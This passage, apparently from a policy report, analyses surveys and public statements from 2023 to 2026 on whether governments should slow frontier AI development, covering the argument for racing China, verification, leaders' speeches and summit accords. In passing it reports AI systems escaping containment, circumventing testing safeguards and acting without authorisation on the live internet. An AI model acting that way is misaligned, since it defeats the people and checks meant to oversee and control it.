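The closest question was about the balance between speed and safety. Of the respondents, 38% chose a "balanced" approach, 32% favoured safety (12% strongly) and 29% favoured speed (2% strongly). A respondent who favoured safety may have wanted only better testing (kind 1).

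Sixty-one percent of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Such agreements restrict how armies use AI but would leave companies free to train stronger models, so they fall under none of the six kinds of restraint. Only 44% had confidence in international coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest figure for any measure on the list.

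Perhaps most relevant, only 10% of respondents would prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier companies are trying to build. This is a preference about where to put effort, so the other 90% may not want the government to restrain developers.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers.

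### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its own members and those of partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and only 12% worked in national government. The respondents represent the American foreign policy establishment better than they represent Pentagon staff.

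In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked only for forecasts, not whether anyone should pause or slow down. One question was how likely it was that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with inspections like those for nuclear material, would be in force by 2035. The answers don't measure support for such a treaty, since a person could badly want one and still think it very unlikely.

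The forecasts show that these experts think a joint slowdown (kind 4) would be hard to achieve. More than 80% expected the rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The largest group thought that a binding agreement, if one came about, would most likely come through a deal between the United States and China. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The summer's break-ins were a modest test of that forecast, and in September the two governments agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. They had already been discussing guardrails in May, though, so the break-ins can't fully explain the agreement.

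### The case for racing

Neither survey tested the argument that officials most often give against slowing down. It has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give a decisive advantage to the country that leads in it.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. An American slowdown would therefore hand China the lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

Someone who accepts all four steps should reject a pause by one country that doesn't wait for the other (kind 5). They could still support a joint slowdown or the tools to prepare for one (kinds 3 and 4), because step 3 no longer holds if China slows too.

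#### How much a lead is worth

The best evidence that a lead in AI matters comes from hacking and warfare. In April 2026 Bessent called Anthropic's model Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software, a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead (Curtis, in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). A country with the best such model could fix its own systems first and attack everyone else's. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a press investigation into a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence believes the exchange has already improved a Russian drone.

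These examples show that better AI is useful in a conflict, but the claim that it gives a decisive advantage is much stronger. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan says only that the country with the biggest AI sector will write the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". Bessent went further and said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

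One objection is that having the best model may matter less than using a good one well. A respondent to the security survey expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to beat its opponents even if its AI was slightly worse. Another thought the decisive contest could be over whose models other governments and armies adopt. A lead may also be temporary. In the CFR survey, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three.

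Supporters of racing can reply that recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. This seems to be the only version of the argument in which the lead is decisive. But AI would also be hardest to control during recursive self-improvement, which makes step 4 harder to defend.

#### Whether China would slow down

Chinese officials have lent some support to Bessent's position. Axios reported that in September China's Foreign Ministry objected to the American companies' calls to slow down, warned against "fear-mongering" and asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development".

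But the ministry was responding to companies whose own government had rejected the same idea. China has not had to respond to an American offer to slow down on equal terms, so its public refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to one. Chinese developers have had safety problems too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an August WIRED report that Kimi K3, one of China's most powerful models, had also escaped containment.

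In May, Bessent told CNBC that China was willing to discuss guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, the United States should seek an agreement while it still leads. But China might refuse, since freezing AI development in both countries would preserve the American lead. It would have more reason to accept terms that let it catch up first, and Bessent would presumably reject those.

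#### Whether anyone could check

Even if China agreed to slow down, American officials would want proof. Anthropic wants a verifiable mechanism for pacing AI development, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, but no such mechanism exists yet.

The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have something physical to look for. According to Mollenkamp, a House committee approved a bill in March 2026 that would require some advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. Its supporters want to stop chips being smuggled to China, but inspectors could use the same feature to find undeclared data centres. The feature would not reveal chips that China made itself, and inspectors could not detect better algorithms by looking for chips or electricity use.

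Respondents to the security survey complained that the US government cannot independently test the AI systems it buys from American companies. The government would presumably find it even harder to check what a Chinese laboratory was doing, which is another reason for doubt.

Imperfect verification would be enough if it exposed cheating before the other side caught up. In April Bessent put the American lead at three to six months. If the United States stopped and China secretly carried on at full speed, China would need about that long to catch up. The United States would still be ahead if inspectors discovered the cheating within two months, but not if they took seven. Inspectors would have less time during a long pause, because China's computing power would grow.

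#### How fast the lead would go

Estimates of the American lead vary. Bessent put it at three to six months, then said a month later that China was "trailing substantially" (IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). Both could be true, since the field moves so fast. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

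A full pause would soon use up a lead that small, but a partial slowdown would take much longer. If the American lead is L months and the United States slows to a fraction s of China's pace, China catches up after L / (1 − s) months. With a six-month lead, China would catch up in six months if the United States stopped completely (s = 0) and in two years if it worked at three quarters of China's pace. With a three-month lead, those times would be three months and one year. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause than against a modest slowdown.

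The formula assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's, which is only partly true. Chinese developers rent frontier-scale American computing power from cloud companies outside China, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A slowdown that also restricted those rentals would hold back some Chinese work and make the lead last longer. But if recursive self-improvement began during the slowdown, losing a few months could matter far more than the formula implies.

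#### A lost lead against a catastrophe

In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Stephan Lang, a former State Department diplomat, gave a more specific reason to fear a Chinese lead, telling Mollenkamp that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent, and that countries that adopted American AI would be more likely to take on American values.

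The security survey asked how much risk of catastrophe was worth accepting for the benefits of leadership in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more and 24% were too uncertain to say. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of the current risk and a level they would accept, 25 put the current risk higher.

These risk estimates don't commit the respondents to supporting a slowdown. The respondents were estimating the risk from AI built anywhere, and some of that risk would remain if only the United States slowed down. A respondent who thought Chinese AI was more dangerous might even want the United States to speed up. The case for a slowdown depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and the institute did not report an estimate of that.

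Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it would raise the chance of losing the lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it would raise that chance from 20% to 60%, and that losing the lead would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. The slowdown would then be worth doing only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than four percentage points (0.4 × 0.1). Only 40% of respondents put the whole risk by 2050 at 5% or more, and anyone who put it below 4% would have to reject the slowdown. But if the slowdown raised the chance of losing the lead by only ten points, as a joint or partial one might, a reduction of just over one point would be enough.

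Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" implies that losing the lead would be so bad that hardly any gain in safety could justify slowing. People who expect human extinction can make the same argument against going too fast. The two sides would therefore have to argue about how likely each outcome is, and Bessent gave no probabilities.

### What serving officials have said

Bessent opposes a pause and has said more about one in public than most serving officials. He made his September remarks at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, where he also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)).

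By November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (Lawder and Freifeld, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after Trump met Xi, he said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The exchange on testing is close to kind 1, but none of these measures would slow the training of new models.

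His stated reason for refusing to pause depends on China, so he sounds like a player in an assurance game who doesn't trust the other side. But he has also called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance", and someone who wants to stay ahead may prefer to keep going even if China stops.

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This applies step 4 of the case for racing to the armed forces. However, the strategy is about how quickly the military adopts AI, and an army could adopt existing models quickly while companies slowed their work on new ones. In a June memorandum, the president told the department to bring frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

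The best evidence of what intelligence staff think comes from the anonymous survey. About a fifth of its respondents with government experience had worked in an intelligence agency, but the institute did not publish their answers separately.

### Former officials, and why they may sound different

Susan Rice, the former national security adviser, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and so supports kind 6, though she may still want the United States to lead in less powerful AI.

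Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote the foreword to the security survey with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. They would fund testing and evaluation before "the capability race everyone is already running", and they warn that releasing models faster without such testing means learning about failures "the hard way". Their advice is close to kind 1, though they also express some doubt about racing.

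Other former officials disagree with them or with each other. Lang thinks it essential that America leads. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Mollenkamp that competition with China is real but that talk of a race is "incomplete". He said people use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits, such as faster construction or overriding state laws. The few former officials named here are freer to differ than Bessent is, but they aren't a movement to slow AI down.

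Serving officials speak for their government and could lose their jobs for publicly contradicting its policy. They may also have negotiations to consider. If Bessent announced that America would slow down regardless of what China did, he would give away a concession he could have traded for a Chinese slowdown. His refusal on 8 September came less than two weeks before he was due to discuss AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

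Retired officials have no government policy to defend, but some now work for organisations with their own interests, and they may no longer see the latest intelligence. A serving official could have seen secret evidence that China would cheat on an agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether such evidence explains why serving officials sound more confident about racing than retired ones.

According to the institute's press release, respondents' strong agreement on the need for mandatory regulation has "not translated into broad public calls for the same", which suggests that private and public views differ. The clearest figure behind that claim covers only cybersecurity. Of the 42 people who answered that section, 93% favoured some regulatory standard for AI's risks in the field. Mauro reports that many of the 111 respondents were still in government. The institute could therefore compare their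 answers on speed and safety with those of people who have left. Similar answers from the two groups in private would suggest that holding office changes what officials say in public more than what they think.

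## What heads of government have said since 2023

In the autumn of 2023, two European leaders quoted a sentence about human extinction that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and hundreds of scientists had signed in May. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the EU's executive, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, read it at the Royal Society in London six weeks later (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

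Neither von der Leyen nor Sunak proposed slowing AI down. Von der Leyen wanted "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework*. Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test their models. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Both positions are kind 1 (disclosure and safety testing), and Sunak's relied on companies giving the government access to their models.

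A week after Sunak's speech, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It asked developers for transparency and safety testing (kind 1 again) but set no limit on what they could build.

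At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a stronger commitment. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is a conditional pause (kind 2), but the promise came from companies rather than leaders, and each company would set its own thresholds.

### Counting sentences in two speeches

Sunak's speech is the best-known example of a leader talking about extinction in 2023, but most of its sentences were about other things. The part about AI in Donald Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026 is a useful comparison, and Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces it at length.

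The same rule applies to both speeches. A sentence counts under catastrophic risk if it mentions large-scale destruction, loss of human control or extinction. It counts under opportunity if it mentions AI's benefits or its power to transform the economy. It counts under competition if it ranks the speaker's country against others or mentions winning. Sentences that plainly refer back to one of these themes also count, and a sentence can count under more than one.

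| Theme | Sunak, October 2023 | Trump, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, presented as a danger | 7 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk, played down or dismissed | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 25 | 2 |
| Competition | 14 | 4 |
| All sentences | 119 | 33 |

Sunak spent about two and a half times as many sentences on opportunity as on catastrophe, though another reader would probably put a few sentences in different rows. He also told people that extinction was not something to be "losing sleep over right now".

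Sunak mostly described the danger of catastrophe, whereas Trump brought it up only to mock the people who warn of it. A count by topic alone would not show this difference, because 8% of the sentences in Sunak's speech and 9% in Trump's touch on catastrophe.

Sunak and Trump also each devoted about 12% of their speech to competition, but they focused on different kinds. In nine of his 14 sentences on competition, Sunak boasted of the country's lead in AI safety, saying for instance that Britain had put more money into it than any other country. Trump said that whoever wins at AI "wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot".

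Two speeches by different men in different countries can't establish a trend. Sunak also devoted his whole speech to AI, which gave him time to mention eye scans, nuclear fusion and benefit tribunals, while Trump spent roughly a tenth of his speech on AI, out of 305 sentences by Roll Call's count. That difference alone could explain why Trump named so few benefits of AI.

### The turn to opportunity in 2025

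France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. The organisers had dropped "safety" from its name and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President J. D. Vance, who is not a head of government, spoke for the United States. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His speech supported none of the six kinds of restraint.

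About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about dangerous AI.

Britain changed its emphasis that winter. In January, Keir Starmer's government, which had replaced Sunak's, published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Days after the Paris summit, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias, but it kept working on the risks of chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which were among the first dangers Sunak had listed. It also continued to test frontier models, including the one that it reported in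 August 2026 had acted without authorisation on the live internet.

Von der Leyen's language on AI changed during her time as European Commission President. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, four months after she had quoted the extinction statement, her priorities for AI included Europe's data and "world-class supercomputers", according to the Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024). They also included strengthening the EU's AI Act, so she had not given up on regulation. In Paris a year later, she said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment.

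In July 2025 the White House published a plan titled *Winning the Race*, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. So the shift reached Washington, London and Brussels. In Europe it was smaller than people sometimes suggest, because opportunity had also been a large theme in 2023 and governments there kept most of the testing and regulation they had started.

The fourth summit, in Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. Its hosts called it the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. The summit's declaration was voluntary and contained nothing stronger than kind 1.

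### Whether 2026 brought the warnings back

After the break-ins of summer 2026, some leaders began warning about AI again, and they asked for more than Sunak had. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, drew up an appeal that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined when it appeared on 21 September, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The English text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security" unless properly managed, and cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

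The leaders wanted "binding" measures and warned that development could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission supporting mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Testing is still kind 1 even when it is mandatory. An oversight body could become part of kind 3 (building the tools to slow later) if governments let it inspect data centres or track chips, but would add little if it only published reports.

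Campaigners wanted the leaders to go further. Mark Brakel, responding for the Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, 2026). His colleague Anthony Aguirre welcomed "calls for pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" at the UN but asked for practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). A leader who called for "pacing" there may have meant kind 3 or kind 4 (a joint slowdown).

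Neither the United States nor China signed the 2026 appeal (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026), though both had signed the less demanding Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The appeal's supporters included Finland, Norway, Iceland and Latvia, which have none of the leading frontier developers and would give up little if those developers had to slow down.

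#### Trump's posts and his speech to the UN

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote six posts on Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes several. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and asked why companies would want rules that would bankrupt them.

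The posts reject all six kinds of restraint. Trump's UN speech eight days later was nearly as firm. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said he would "encourage it, not rein it in". But he also said "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in if we have to". A power to stop a dangerous system would be kind 2, but Trump named no danger that would lead him to use it, so the remark is too vague to count.

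#### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after the UN speech, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not specifically for AI that would far exceed human ability.

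The accord is a form of kind 1. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If an auditor found that a company had ignored its own safety plan, the company could keep training its next model while it fixed the problem.

The president calls the danger a hoax, yet he asked companies for outside audits. He may want them because they also deal with dangers he does accept, such as hacking, or because they reassure voters. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The midterm elections, in which data centres had become a major issue, were five weeks away.

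#### The talks with Xi and the Paris Call

Trump's talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, led to more cooperation than Trump's posts suggested. The September agreement to alert each other to serious AI incidents is close to kind 1, but it applies to governments, not developers. The November agreement that Bessent reported, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, fits none of the six kinds. Both governments still described AI as a contest. On 13 September, before Xi visited Washington, China's minister of state security had called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition".

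*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the governments and companies that joined the Paris Call of 9 November promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This promise is also kind 1. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

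The events of 2026 therefore led some governments, but not the American one, to return to their earlier language. The events had less effect on policy. None of the appeals and agreements that leaders signed that autumn would have required a frontier company to train its next model more slowly.

### Why the language changed

Changes of government explain a good deal in the United States but much less in Europe. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as an "accelerationist from the start", so the change in 2025 was mostly a change of president. Von der Leyen, however, held the same office throughout. In Britain, the new government had won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, which was more than Sunak had offered. If party had been the main cause, Britain would have moved towards restraint.

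The desire for investment fits the European cases better. Starmer wanted growth and von der Leyen wanted €200 billion in investment, and both needed AI companies and their backers to feel welcome. But Sunak had the same motive in 2023, when he argued that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain. The motive therefore does not always lead a politician to talk less about danger. Its effect may depend on whether investors see safety as a selling point or a cost, and by 2025 many saw it as a cost.

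Trump, like Bessent, cited rivalry with China as one reason to move fast. That rivalry explains the American position better than the British or European one, since neither Britain nor the EU was close to leading in frontier models. British and European leaders who spoke of a race were largely arguing for catching up, with the United States as much as with China.

Leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds. Someone who took the 2023 warnings seriously could have become less worried by 2025, when more capable models had arrived without a catastrophe. If this was an important reason for the shift, leaders would probably have said so and explained which dangers now seemed less likely. In his Paris speech, Vance argued mainly that regulation would do harm. In his UN speech, Trump focused on the character of the people giving the warnings, whom he described as the "same group of people"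 who had exaggerated climate change. Even if he believes this, it would be a poor reason to revise an estimate of the risk.

The September 2026 appeal is better evidence that leaders sincerely changed their minds, because its signatories cited specific things that AI systems had just done. The break-ins gave anyone who had dismissed loss of control as speculation good reason to reconsider. The leaders may also have had other motives, such as wanting smaller countries to have some say over a technology that American and Chinese companies control.

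### What a speech shows about belief

Leaders adjust what they say to the audience. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement came out, Sunak told technology executives that this was "a moment of huge opportunity" and that Britain must act quickly to stay one of the world's tech capitals (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). By October he was telling the Royal Society that humanity might lose control of AI. He could have believed both all along, though comparing only these two speeches would suggest that he changed his mind.

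A leader's warning is usually better evidence of private belief than a reassurance, because leaders have many reasons to sound calm. Share prices were falling when Trump wrote his posts, for example. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that leaders who privately fear a catastrophe give a reassuring speech 60% of the time and a warning otherwise, while leaders who don't fear one give a reassuring speech 90% of the time. An observer who thought the two kinds of leader equally likely beforehand should put the chance of private fear at 40% after a reassurance (0.6 / 1.5) and 80% after a warning (0.4 / 0.5). A warning is weaker evidence when the leader risks nothing by giving it, as may be true in countries without a frontier company.

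Trump's posts are therefore good evidence of the policy he wants and weaker evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. They also make that policy harder for him to abandon, since he would look foolish if he ordered a slowdown because of a danger he had called a hoax.

His administration's handling of the accord may be more informative than his statements. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine reported that officials were also considering making the framework binding. That would place a legal duty on American companies, which Sunak declined to do to anyone in his speech warning of extinction.

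## Surveys of legislators, their staff and local officials

Legislators' speeches are as hard to interpret as those of presidents and prime ministers. A confidential survey might show what legislators really think, but only one published survey of legislators or their aides, a 2023 poll of British members of parliament (MPs), seems to have included a question about the pace of AI development. None seems to have measured support for a pause, a joint slowdown or a superintelligence ban. Most covered whether governments should regulate AI, but a legislator can support regulation and still want companies to build stronger models as fast as they can.

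### Why politicians are hard to survey

The US Congress has only 535 voting members and the House of Commons 650, and most politicians ignore questionnaires, so 100 responses from either is a good result. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, inviting them to take an online survey about AI. They received responses from 129 offices, a rate of about 2%, which they call typical. They count offices, presumably because aides completed some of the surveys.

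Other pollsters survey aides on purpose. Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass 2025* (2025) collects a year of polls of senior congressional staff, including some questions about what "the member of Congress you work for" thinks. An aide will probably know where the member stands on tariffs, but the two may never have discussed a pause in AI development. News reports can also present aides' views as those of legislators. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* used a survey of "top Hill staffers" to report what "most lawmakers" wanted.

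Politicians also answer pollsters cautiously. A legislator who said companies should stop training stronger models could lose donors if the answer leaked, whereas calling for sensible regulation offends almost nobody.

### The British poll that asked about pace

Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy and advocacy, commissioned YouGov to survey MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), the 108 MPs who answered were representative of the Commons. Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 45% thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed. Sixty percent said they put safety first in the rollout of AI, and 14% put innovation and growth first.

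Neither answer names a policy, so neither fits any of the six kinds of restraint. The question about rollout was also about how people use AI, not how fast companies build stronger models. Only 23% of the MPs said they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, so many had probably not thought about particular policies.

The poll also predates the 2024 general election, which replaced about half of the House. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a superintelligence ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). No comparable poll on the pace of AI seems to exist for the European Parliament or any other parliament in Europe.

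#### How precise a poll of 100 MPs can be

Suppose that a pollster draws 100 MPs at random from the 650, all of them answer, and half say that AI is developing too fast. If the House were extremely large, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 9.8 percentage points

But 100 people are a sizeable part of 650, so the pollster has less to guess about the rest. Statisticians allow for this with the finite population correction:

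√((650 − 100) / (650 − 1)) = 0.92

Multiplying the two gives a margin of 9.0 points, so the share in the whole House is probably between 41% and 59%. The same method gives a margin of 8.6 points for YouGov's result of 45% among 108 MPs, so the poll can't show whether most MPs thought AI was developing too fast. The 23-point lead over those who disagreed is too large to be due to chance, since its margin is about 13 points.

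These margins assume a random sample, but MPs choose whether to answer polls. If 100 MPs answered and the 550 who refused were 11 points less likely to think AI was developing too fast, the poll would overstate the share of all MPs who think so by 9.3 points (550/650 × 11), which is more than the margin of error. With 200 respondents, the margin would fall to 5.8 points, but the poll would still overstate the share by 7.6 points if the other 450 MPs differed by the same 11 points.

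A pollster can calculate the margin of error from the sample, but has to guess how much the MPs who didn't respond differ from those who did. AI Impacts had to make the same guess about the researchers who didn't answer its survey. Matching the sample to the House by party helps only if party explains the difference. MPs who answer a questionnaire about AI may have stronger views on it than colleagues in their party who don't.

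### State and local politicians in the United States

Of the state legislators who answered Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six percent supported the careful management of AI, but this means very little because hardly anyone would oppose careful management. Forty-five percent supported a more specific proposal, a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which is close to kind 1 (disclosure and safety testing). Jacobson and colleagues report no question about slowing or pausing AI.

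The sample also overrepresented Republicans, who made up 65% of respondents but 54% of state legislators. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Excluding the few independents, about 48% of respondents favoured formal regulation. Weighting each party by its actual share of state legislators raises that figure to 51%.

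Local politicians are far more numerous, so surveys of them can have larger samples. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls such officials for researchers, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

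| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Different people answered each time, but the overall rise of 18 points is about three times its margin of error. This is the best evidence that any group of American politicians quickly changed its views on AI.

Hatz and colleagues also gave each official five policies, drawn at random from a list of 15, and asked whether each would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Stricter data privacy was the most popular, with 80% support. Rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which are close to kind 1, had 72%. The list also included a universal basic income, which 58% opposed, and a ban on police use of facial recognition. None of the 15 would limit how capable companies may make their models. Two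 of them, subsidies for American chipmaking and immigration reform for AI developers, could well speed up AI development.

The share of officials who expected the overall effect of AI up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Some might have supported a slowdown if Hatz and colleagues had offered that option, though pessimism can also lead people to ask for retraining schemes, which 76% wanted. Most respondents did not expect their local government to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

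### What congressional aides and federal officials say

CNCT asked congressional aides who should regulate AI in its recurring poll, Capitol Pulse. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, 37% wanted federal rules alone, 3% wanted only state rules, and 3% wanted the president to regulate by executive order. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* reported the result on 3 February 2026.

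The question was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Aides could have chosen "federal rules alone" whether they wanted a strict federal ban on superintelligence or a single weak federal law. HillFaith doesn't say how many aides answered or how CNCT found them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Capitol Pulse has also published results on AI questions that were not about pace. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of aides preferred regulation by government to regulation by private industry. That figure is the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, which would be the overall share only if the two groups were the same size. The article also gives 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones, and the overall share must lie between those figures, so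 the party groups probably differed in size and the true share was probably around 90%. HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* reports a later poll in which 63% opposed government ownership of stakes in AI companies.

Punchbowl News and LSG, a public affairs firm, have mostly asked senior aides for forecasts about AI bills. In November 2025, a quarter of them thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules in 2026. By April 2026, only 11% expected the current Congress to pass a federal AI framework, according to the firms' poll, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Like the forecasts in the CFR survey, these don't measure support, though the aides' hopes may have influenced them, since 38% of Republican aides expected preemption to pass, compared with 11% of Democratic aides. The samples are small. An earlier round, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024), had 135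 respondents.

In the largest survey, the consultancy Penta Group questioned 2,060 people between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Asked which areas were "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation", 51% put AI in their top three. Cryptocurrencies and other digital assets came second with 34% (Penta Group, *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, 2026). The question did not specify what the regulation should do. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of security practitioners did ask about the balance between speed and safety.

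The 2,060 respondents are also a mixed group. Penta describes them as federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, together with "key opinion formers", a term it does not define. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) left the opinion formers out of its description of the sample. Members of Congress would have made up only 26% of the sample even if all of them had taken part, and their real share must be far lower. Penta's summary gives no response rate or separate result for legislators.

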